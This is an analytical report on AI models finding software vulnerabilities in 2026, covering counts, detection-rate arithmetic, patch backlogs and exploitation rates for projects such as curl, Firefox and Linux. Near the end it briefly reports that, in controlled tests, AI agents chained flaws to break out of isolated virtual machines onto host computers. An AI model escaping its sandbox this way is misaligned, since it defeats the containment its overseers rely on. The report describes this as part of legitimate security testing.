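Oracle, best known for its database, patched 1,449 vulnerabilities across its products in July 2026, up from 309 in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). These totals do not show how many of the vulnerabilities were in the database or how many AI found.

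Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code added 5,500 by October. The first figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Human review limits the open-source figure, because people haven't yet checked most of Anthropic's candidates. Outsiders can't check the partners' claims or use them to calculate vulnerability density.

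### Whether size, age or past audits made a difference

None of these surveys breaks down its results by project size, age or previous audits. Unit 42 charts the sizes of the projects it scanned, but not how many flaws it found at each size. Anthropic names the projects only for findings it has published.

In November the dashboard listed about 95 public CVEs, with 13 in wolfSSL and 12 each in the office suite LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. Linux, which is far larger, had two. PostgreSQL and OpenSSL had one each, and curl had none. The list leaves out findings that are still private, and maintainers differ in how quickly they issue CVEs, so the counts cannot be used to rank the projects by remaining flaws.

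The PostgreSQL entry adds to the limited evidence on databases. The flaw, which Claude rated high severity, is in the code that handles a new connection before login. An attacker can make a function call itself without limit by alternating between two kinds of encryption request.

The choice of projects also limits the comparison. Anthropic picked software that many people depend on. For its scanning service, it prefers established projects and usually turns away new ones, according to its *OSS Scanner* (2026). A fair test of whether obscure code has more flaws would have to include such code and record the line count, age, past audits and search effort for every project, including those where the model found nothing.

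TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports on a smaller Anthropic study, in which Claude found nearly 500 issues in 25 large projects totaling more than five million lines. That is about 0.1 issues per thousand lines, but many of the issues are code that attackers can reach unnecessarily rather than vulnerabilities.

In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote machines, anyone who connected could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code, although the feature was off by default. The developers then changed the program so that people who have not logged in can no longer reach about 20 per cent of its code. This stops attackers without a login from exploiting any undiscovered flaws in that code.

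### The patching backlog

In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that the main limit on security had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. Its own numbers support this. Between May and November, the outside firms reviewed about 4,500 candidate findings while the models produced nearly 15,000 more, so the backlog grew from about 21,000 to 31,600. At that pace, the firms would need more than three years to clear it, even if the models found nothing more.

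Anthropic has tried to get around this by sending unreviewed findings directly to maintainers who agree to take them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) presents OSS Scanner as a way to do this on a larger scale. But maintainers then have to check the findings themselves, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down in May. The share of reports that maintainers had answered fell from 91 per cent in May to 71 per cent in November.

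The share of reported flaws that had a patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent over the same period. In May, Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that some projects fix flaws without announcing the fix. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The number of patches is in dispute. Garrity counted 217 fixed findings in Anthropic's ledger in November, while the dashboard showed 629. The ledger withholds some details until a disclosure deadline passes, which may explain part of the gap. In June, Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has since published many individual findings, but most remain private.

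Waiting is also risky because other people may find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish high- and critical-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, partly because it sees flaws being rediscovered more often as models improve (Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026)). The new deadline puts more pressure on maintainers who are already behind, though Anthropic will make exceptions for software that is hard to update.

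### How many of these flaws attackers use

So far, attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists of vulnerabilities whose finders credited AI, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3 per cent. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 exploited vulnerabilities from all sources to its catalogue, equal to 1.4 per cent of the CVEs published in that period.

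The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 1.3 per cent is a share of particular flaws, while the 495 include older flaws that attackers had only recently begun to use. Still, Garrity's data show no sign that attackers prefer flaws found by AI.

It may be too early to see an effect. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing began in April and that similar programmes from Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. Among the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, the median time from CVE publication to known exploitation was 80 days, so attackers had little time to use anything published in May or June. Many of the flaws AI found were also still private. Published CVEs rose by 45 per cent compared with the previous six months, and exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent.

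Garrity traced 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's findings and found that attackers had exploited one. That flaw, an SQL injection in the publishing platform Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Platforms of this kind accounted for a third of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck recorded in those six months.

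## What the number of findings says about the model and the code

The number of findings is the number of flaws present multiplied by the detection rate, and one scan does not reveal either figure. A scan that finds 271 flaws could have detected about 90% of the flaws in a program with 300, or 1% of those in a program with 27,100.

Comparing two scans helps if either the number of flaws present or the share detected is the same in both. When two models search the same code, the number of flaws present is the same, so the ratio of their findings is the ratio of their detection rates. When one model searches two programs, the ratio of the findings is the ratio of flaws present only if the model detects the same share in both. That is unlikely if one program has had far more auditing, because auditing tends to remove the flaws that are easy to find and leave the hard ones.

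### Easy flaws, hard flaws and repeated runs

A model can find a flaw on one run and miss it on the next, so most scans use many runs. The probability formula for fuzzing applies here too, with runs in place of inputs. If one run finds a particular flaw with probability p, k independent runs find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Multiplying by n, the number of flaws of that kind, and adding up over every kind gives:

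- expected findings = Σ n(1 − (1 − p)^k)

Take an audited project with one easy flaw and 20 hard ones, and a large system with 100 easy flaws and 400 hard ones. An old model and a new model each search both programs ten times, with these invented detection rates:

| | Easy flaw, one run | Easy flaw, ten runs | Hard flaw, one run | Hard flaw, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 97.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
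| New model | 50% | 99.9% | 2% | 18.3% |

The formula then gives the expected findings:

| Program | Old model | New model | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited project | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Large system | 101 | 173 | 72 | 1.7 |

The new model is 20 times better at finding a hard flaw in a single run, but its total for the large system rises by only 70 per cent, because the old model had already found nearly all the easy flaws. The total for the audited project rises by a larger factor, but the counts are too small to be reliable. The new model has about a one in ten chance of finding two or fewer flaws there, and anyone who saw the count rise from one to two would reasonably conclude that little had changed. In the large system, the new model's count would nearly always fall between about 158 and 188, so the increase would be obvious.

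The counts also exaggerate the difference between the two codebases. The large system has 24 times as many flaws as the audited project, but the old model finds 86 times as many in the large system and the new model finds 37 times as many. Both models mostly detect easy flaws, and few of those remain in the audited project.

The formula assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of success, p. In practice, runs of the same model miss some of the same flaws, and if p is zero for a flaw, no number of runs will find it. Also, k is the number of runs over each part of the code, so ten runs over a system 80 times as large take about 80 times as much compute.

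Better models seem mostly to raise p for known types of flaw. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, AI tools had so far reported only new instances of known types of vulnerability in curl.

### Yield per thousand lines in curl and Firefox

Mythos found 271 times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox as in curl, but Firefox also has about 80 times as much C and C++ code. The size comparison uses curl's own line count and the closest match for Firefox, Open Hub's figure of 14.4 million lines, excluding blank lines.

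In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find vulnerabilities, and said the model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity (Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026)). By coincidence, curl's team had also confirmed 81 vulnerabilities from all sources that year.

| Search | Flaws | Lines | Flaws per thousand lines |
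|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | 1 | 178,000 | 0.006 |
| Earlier AI tools on curl | about 12 | 178,000 | 0.07 |
| Mythos on Firefox 150 | 271 | 14.4 million | 0.019 |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox, high severity only | 81 | 14.4 million | 0.006 |
| Everyone searching curl, January to mid-November 2026 | 81 | 185,000 | 0.44 |

After adjusting for size, Mythos's yield in Firefox was a little over three times its yield in curl. Even that difference could be due to chance, because at Firefox's yield, Mythos would average 3.3 findings in a program of curl's size and would have one or none about 15 per cent of the time.

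The comparison depends on which lines are counted. Including Firefox's other languages lowers its yield to 0.007, almost the same as curl's. Counting only the 64,000 lines of curl that the model read line by line raises curl's yield to 0.016, almost the same as Firefox's 0.019 without those other languages. Mozilla's harness also searched only selected files, so the yield in the code it searched must be higher than 0.019. Firefox's larger total therefore mostly reflects its larger codebase.

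Lines of code are also an unstable unit, because the same program can be much longer in another language. In November, one of two projects offering Rust rewrites of curl had turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, estimates that a Rust version would still have had 67 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities. The density would therefore fall by more than half, from 0.44 to 0.20 per thousand lines, with only 17 per cent fewer vulnerabilities.

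The severity ratings for the two programs are hard to compare because Mozilla and curl's team rate flaws differently. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, and curl's team rated its one flaw low. But Mozilla bases its ratings on symptoms such as a use-after-free. curl's June release fixed flaws with the same kinds of symptoms, including a double free, and its team rated none of them above medium. Some of these might well have been rated high under Mozilla's rule, although others arise only when an application uses curl's library in an unusual way.

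Severity ratings can also be too low. GPT-6 Cyber identified 30 known Firefox flaws as more severe than people had reported, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). If a project accepted such corrections, its count of high-severity flaws would rise without anyone finding a new one.

The search effort differed too. Mozilla used its automated harness, while the curl scan was a self-described "hand-driven analysis" in which one session used helper models to read files. Nobody has published the number of runs over each file for either program, so k is unknown for both.

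### Which tool searched first

A tool has less to find in code that another tool has already searched. If the old model searches the large system in the example and the developers fix everything it finds, the new model can find only what the old one missed.

| Order | First scan finds | Second scan finds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, then new model | 101 | 75 | 176 |
| New model, then old model | 173 | 3 | 176 |

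If an older model searches the code first, a better model that searches it later finds fewer flaws and looks worse. Mythos had this disadvantage when it searched curl, because other AI tools had already led to a dozen or more CVEs there.

Scan order cannot fully explain why the model found only one vulnerability, because the people who searched afterwards had the same disadvantage and still found 17 more in time for the June release. The 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox are strong evidence because Mozilla had already been scanning the browser with several AI models for most of the year. Some of those flaws may have entered the code after the earlier scans, so those scans did not necessarily miss all of them.

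Mythos's result also looks fairly normal for a single search of curl at the time. In early June, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in a project with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. By the end of the following week, the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). The record total came from many searches, most of which found very little. By its own count, AISLE found six of the 18 vulnerabilities in the June release, the next most successful AI company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

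The number of flaws credited to a model also depends on how many people can use it. In May, few people had access to Mythos, while anyone could pay to use several competing models. Security.NL reported that Stenberg said none of the other new curl vulnerabilities had come from Mythos, and that he added there were plenty of good models. Because so few people could try Mythos on curl, its absence from the credits is weak evidence about its detection rate.

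### Harness and budget

Fort cites AISLE's success with curl in August, after Mythos and OpenAI's tool had stopped finding anything new, as evidence that the system around a model matters more than the model. Kroah-Hartman replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern in Linux and had "no idea" what AISLE was doing differently. His remark extends the result to a much larger program, but he gave no counts or costs, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the system around the model.

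*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that a harness can make results misleading. ("Bugonomics" is the paper's word for how the cost and value of vulnerabilities change as AI makes them cheaper to find.) If engineers build tools around one known type of flaw, the system will find more flaws of that type, but part of that ability comes from the tools and may not carry over to other types. This is a particular problem for logic flaws, which depend on what each program is supposed to do and seldom share a pattern that a tool could look for.

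They also warn against testing a model on a flaw that somebody has already found. Telling the model which component to examine removes most of the search. A model might recognise a flaw immediately when given the right file, but need hundreds of runs to find that file unaided.

A model may find more flaws because it is better or because it was run more times. In the earlier example, the old model would need about 200 runs to find as many hard flaws as the new model finds in ten. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell that the new model finds about 20 times as many of these flaws per run.

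OpenAI's scan of Linux is one of the few for which a cost is public. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) puts it at about $1.21 million for use of the model. The system scanned a version of the kernel from mid-October 2026, and the number of flaws shrank at each step:

1. The agents reported 2,308 suspected flaws.
2. They could reproduce 1,724 of them.
3. They built working attacks for 1,169 cases, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine.
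4. Merging cases that the same patch would fix left 948.

The cost was therefore about $700 per reproduced flaw, or $1,280 per distinct flaw with a working attack. Spread over Linux's roughly 32 million lines, it was $37 per thousand lines. At that rate, a scan of curl would cost $6,600. Nobody has published the cost of the May scan of curl, so it is impossible to say whether Mythos searched curl more or less thoroughly than Linux was searched.

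OpenAI also says that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced working attacks for only 166 Linux flaws with the same testing system. Sharing a testing system makes this a better comparison of models than the curl and Firefox totals. But a model that was better at building attacks would score higher even if it detected no more flaws, and the comparison is fair only if OpenAI gave both models the same number of runs.

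The cost of checking reports also limits the count. Pesoli and colleagues consider the 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla early in 2026, which revealed 22 vulnerabilities. If an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour spends half an hour to two hours on each report, checking costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. These figures are illustrative because Mozilla has not published how many hours it spent. A project with few experts may confirm fewer flaws than a rich company would from the same reports.

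### Reporting rules and who publishes

The number of vulnerabilities a project reports can depend heavily on its rules for what counts as one. In November, Anthropic's scanning service emailed curl a set of reports. Curl's team accepted five as vulnerabilities, or 0.03 per thousand lines of code, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Counting those 36 as well would have raised the rate to 0.22. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs that Anthropic itself did not consider vulnerabilities (Stenberg).

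A pause in accepting reports can lower the number of vulnerabilities fixed in a release, even if the code is no safer. curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because they needed a rest. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, lists nine security fixes in the release that followed. The release before it had 18, and the one after it had 22.

Reports arrived at more than one a day in May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's account in Willison (2026), *26th May 2026*. By late October, the rate was about ten a day. Someone running a tool in October therefore faced far more competition than someone running the same tool in May, and a rival could report a flaw first and get the credit.

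A change in the rules for CVE numbers could affect many projects at once. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla began publishing each memory-safety flaw separately because it expects such a change. If other companies do the same, their totals will rise without any change in their code or in the models that search it.

The people who publish these figures also have reasons to prefer high or low counts. OpenAI released its Linux and Firefox figures as it launched a product, and AISLE sells code scanning. Maintainers have the opposite incentive, since each confirmed vulnerability means more work. curl's team raised its standard for low-severity flaws in the year that reports overwhelmed it. That may have been the right decision, but it makes the later counts lower than they would have been under the old standard.

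Selective publication would exaggerate results even if every published number were accurate. Suppose ten companies scan curl with equally good tools that find three flaws on average. By luck alone, the most successful company will typically find about six. If only that company publishes its result, its tool looks twice as good as it is. Pesoli and colleagues note that well-funded organisations publish most of the results, while failed or abandoned searches seldom become public.

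They propose that anyone reporting a scan give the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones, the number of reports before and after removing duplicates, the number accepted, their severity, and the hours people spent checking the reports. These figures would fill in much of the formula. A model's detection rate would still be unknown, but readers could see whether a low count came from ten runs or ten thousand.

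### Whether an old flaw is a better find

Announcements of AI discoveries often mention how long a flaw had been in the code. Pesoli and colleagues call this a weak measure of quality because a flaw's age does not show whether an attacker can reach it, how much damage it could do, or how hard it was to find. The public record shows only that nobody had fixed the flaw, and an intelligence agency or a private seller of attacks may have known about it for years.

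The evidence supports the view that older flaws are not necessarily more severe. curl's most serious flaw of 2026 had been in released versions for about 20 months, while its 25-year-old flaw was rated no higher than medium. The 17-year-old flaw that Mythos found in FreeBSD was far more dangerous than the 27-year-old one it found in OpenBSD. The large study of Linux found practically no link between a flaw's severity and its lifetime.

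An unfixed flaw may already be known to someone. RAND's study followed many flaws that a private group had kept secret for years. In OpenAI's scan of Linux, 588 of the 948 flaws with working attacks were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, so somebody already knew about the other 360 (38 per cent).

The argument is weaker on difficulty. Suppose a program starts with 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and each year searchers find half of the remaining easy flaws and 1 per cent of the remaining hard ones. After 20 years, about 82 hard flaws and almost certainly no easy ones are left, so any flaw found after that was hard for the earlier searchers to find. In the c/t model, the average λ of the flaws found after effort t is 1/t, so flaws found after 16 team-years are on average 16 times as hard to find as those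 found after one.

A flaw's age indicates how hard it is to find only if people were searching for it. If nobody had looked at a program for 20 years, even its easy flaws would still be there. Reviewers reread OpenBSD's code for decades without finding its flaw, but they had probably skipped the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, so the OpenBSD flaw is better evidence of the model's skill.

A flaw's age is also informative only if some flaws are harder to find than others, as the fuzzing experiments and duplicate reports suggest. If all flaws were equally hard to find, an old one would have gone unfound only by chance.

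The age of the oldest flaw in a large scan is much less informative. If flaws last 4.1 years on average and follow the exponential curve, the oldest of ten random flaws will be about 12 years old and the oldest of 200 about 24, though the second figure is rough because the curve has been checked only up to about 14 years. The oldest flaw in a scan that finds more flaws will therefore usually be older, even if the model is no better at finding old flaws. The ages of all the findings together are more useful, as in the earlier comparison of OpenSSL's flaws with the curve.

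### What to expect from other code

The formula suggests what AI scans should find in code with a different history from curl's or Firefox's. Most scans of a heavily audited library should find a handful of flaws, mainly minor ones, and the count should vary so much by chance that it is nearly useless for ranking models. A tool that works differently should still find more flaws after other tools have stopped finding any. Each scan of a large system should find dozens or hundreds of flaws, and the total should keep growing slowly as the budget increases.

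Outsiders have not searched in-house code for flaws, so a first scan should find many easy ones, including serious ones. The next scan with the same tool should find far fewer. The owner also has an advantage because outsiders usually cannot read the source. In one of OpenAI's controlled tests of its own systems, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several vulnerabilities to break out of isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

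Industrial software is probably similar. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, put an AI model on a mock power plant's network and gave it almost no information. The model found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, which trigger circuit breakers during faults. One would expect a model to find flaws with so little help in code that few people have searched, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single test with no count of the lines of code.

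In embedded code, the flaws that matter most are often ones that someone has already fixed elsewhere. Thousands of Windows programs use curl's library, and many install their own copy. A large US power company once asked curl's maintainers to update a vulnerable copy it found in a Windows system folder. They couldn't, because an unknown program had installed the file and only that program's maker knew how it had been built. When an AI tool finds a flaw in curl, users of the current version become safer, but anyone with an old copy is exposed to a published flaw. Several of AISLE's June findings affected only programs that embed the library, whose users may not know it is there.

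Abandoned code is even worse, because nobody fixes its flaws. If the large system from the example were abandoned, any attacker would find about 101 flaws with the old model and about 173 with the new one. If an owner scanned it with the old model and fixed the findings, those numbers would fall to about seven and 75. Abandoned code gets no new flaws, since nobody adds code to it, but the existing ones remain and become better known.

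These expectations could turn out to be wrong, and for each type of code there is something that would show it.

| Type of code | Expected result | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily audited library | A few minor flaws per scan, with more from each new method | Several unrelated tools with large budgets find no old flaws for a year or more |
| Large system | Hundreds of flaws, with each doubling of the budget adding a similar number | Findings double whenever the budget doubles, or stop completely |
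| In-house or industrial code | Many easy flaws at first, then a steep fall | A first scan finds no more per thousand lines than in curl, under the same rules and effort |
| Embedded copies | Mostly flaws that the original project has already fixed | Most flaws in old copies are still unknown to the original project |
| Abandoned code | The same flaws in scan after scan | Different searchers with the same tool keep finding different flaws |

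The public figures so far show little sign that vulnerabilities are running out. Google's security researchers reported in October that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had more than doubled since January. Also in October, Stenberg expected no decline in reports to curl for at least several months.

The first hint of a change came from Linux, where Torvalds wrote on 8 November that "fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", and added that this "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. If he is right, the queue of reported flaws is getting shorter. The number of undiscovered flaws could still be large, and OpenAI had disclosed hundreds of new Linux findings only days earlier. To measure whether undiscovered flaws are running out, somebody would have to run the same model with the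 same harness and budget every few months, and count only the flaws that were already in the code during the previous scan.
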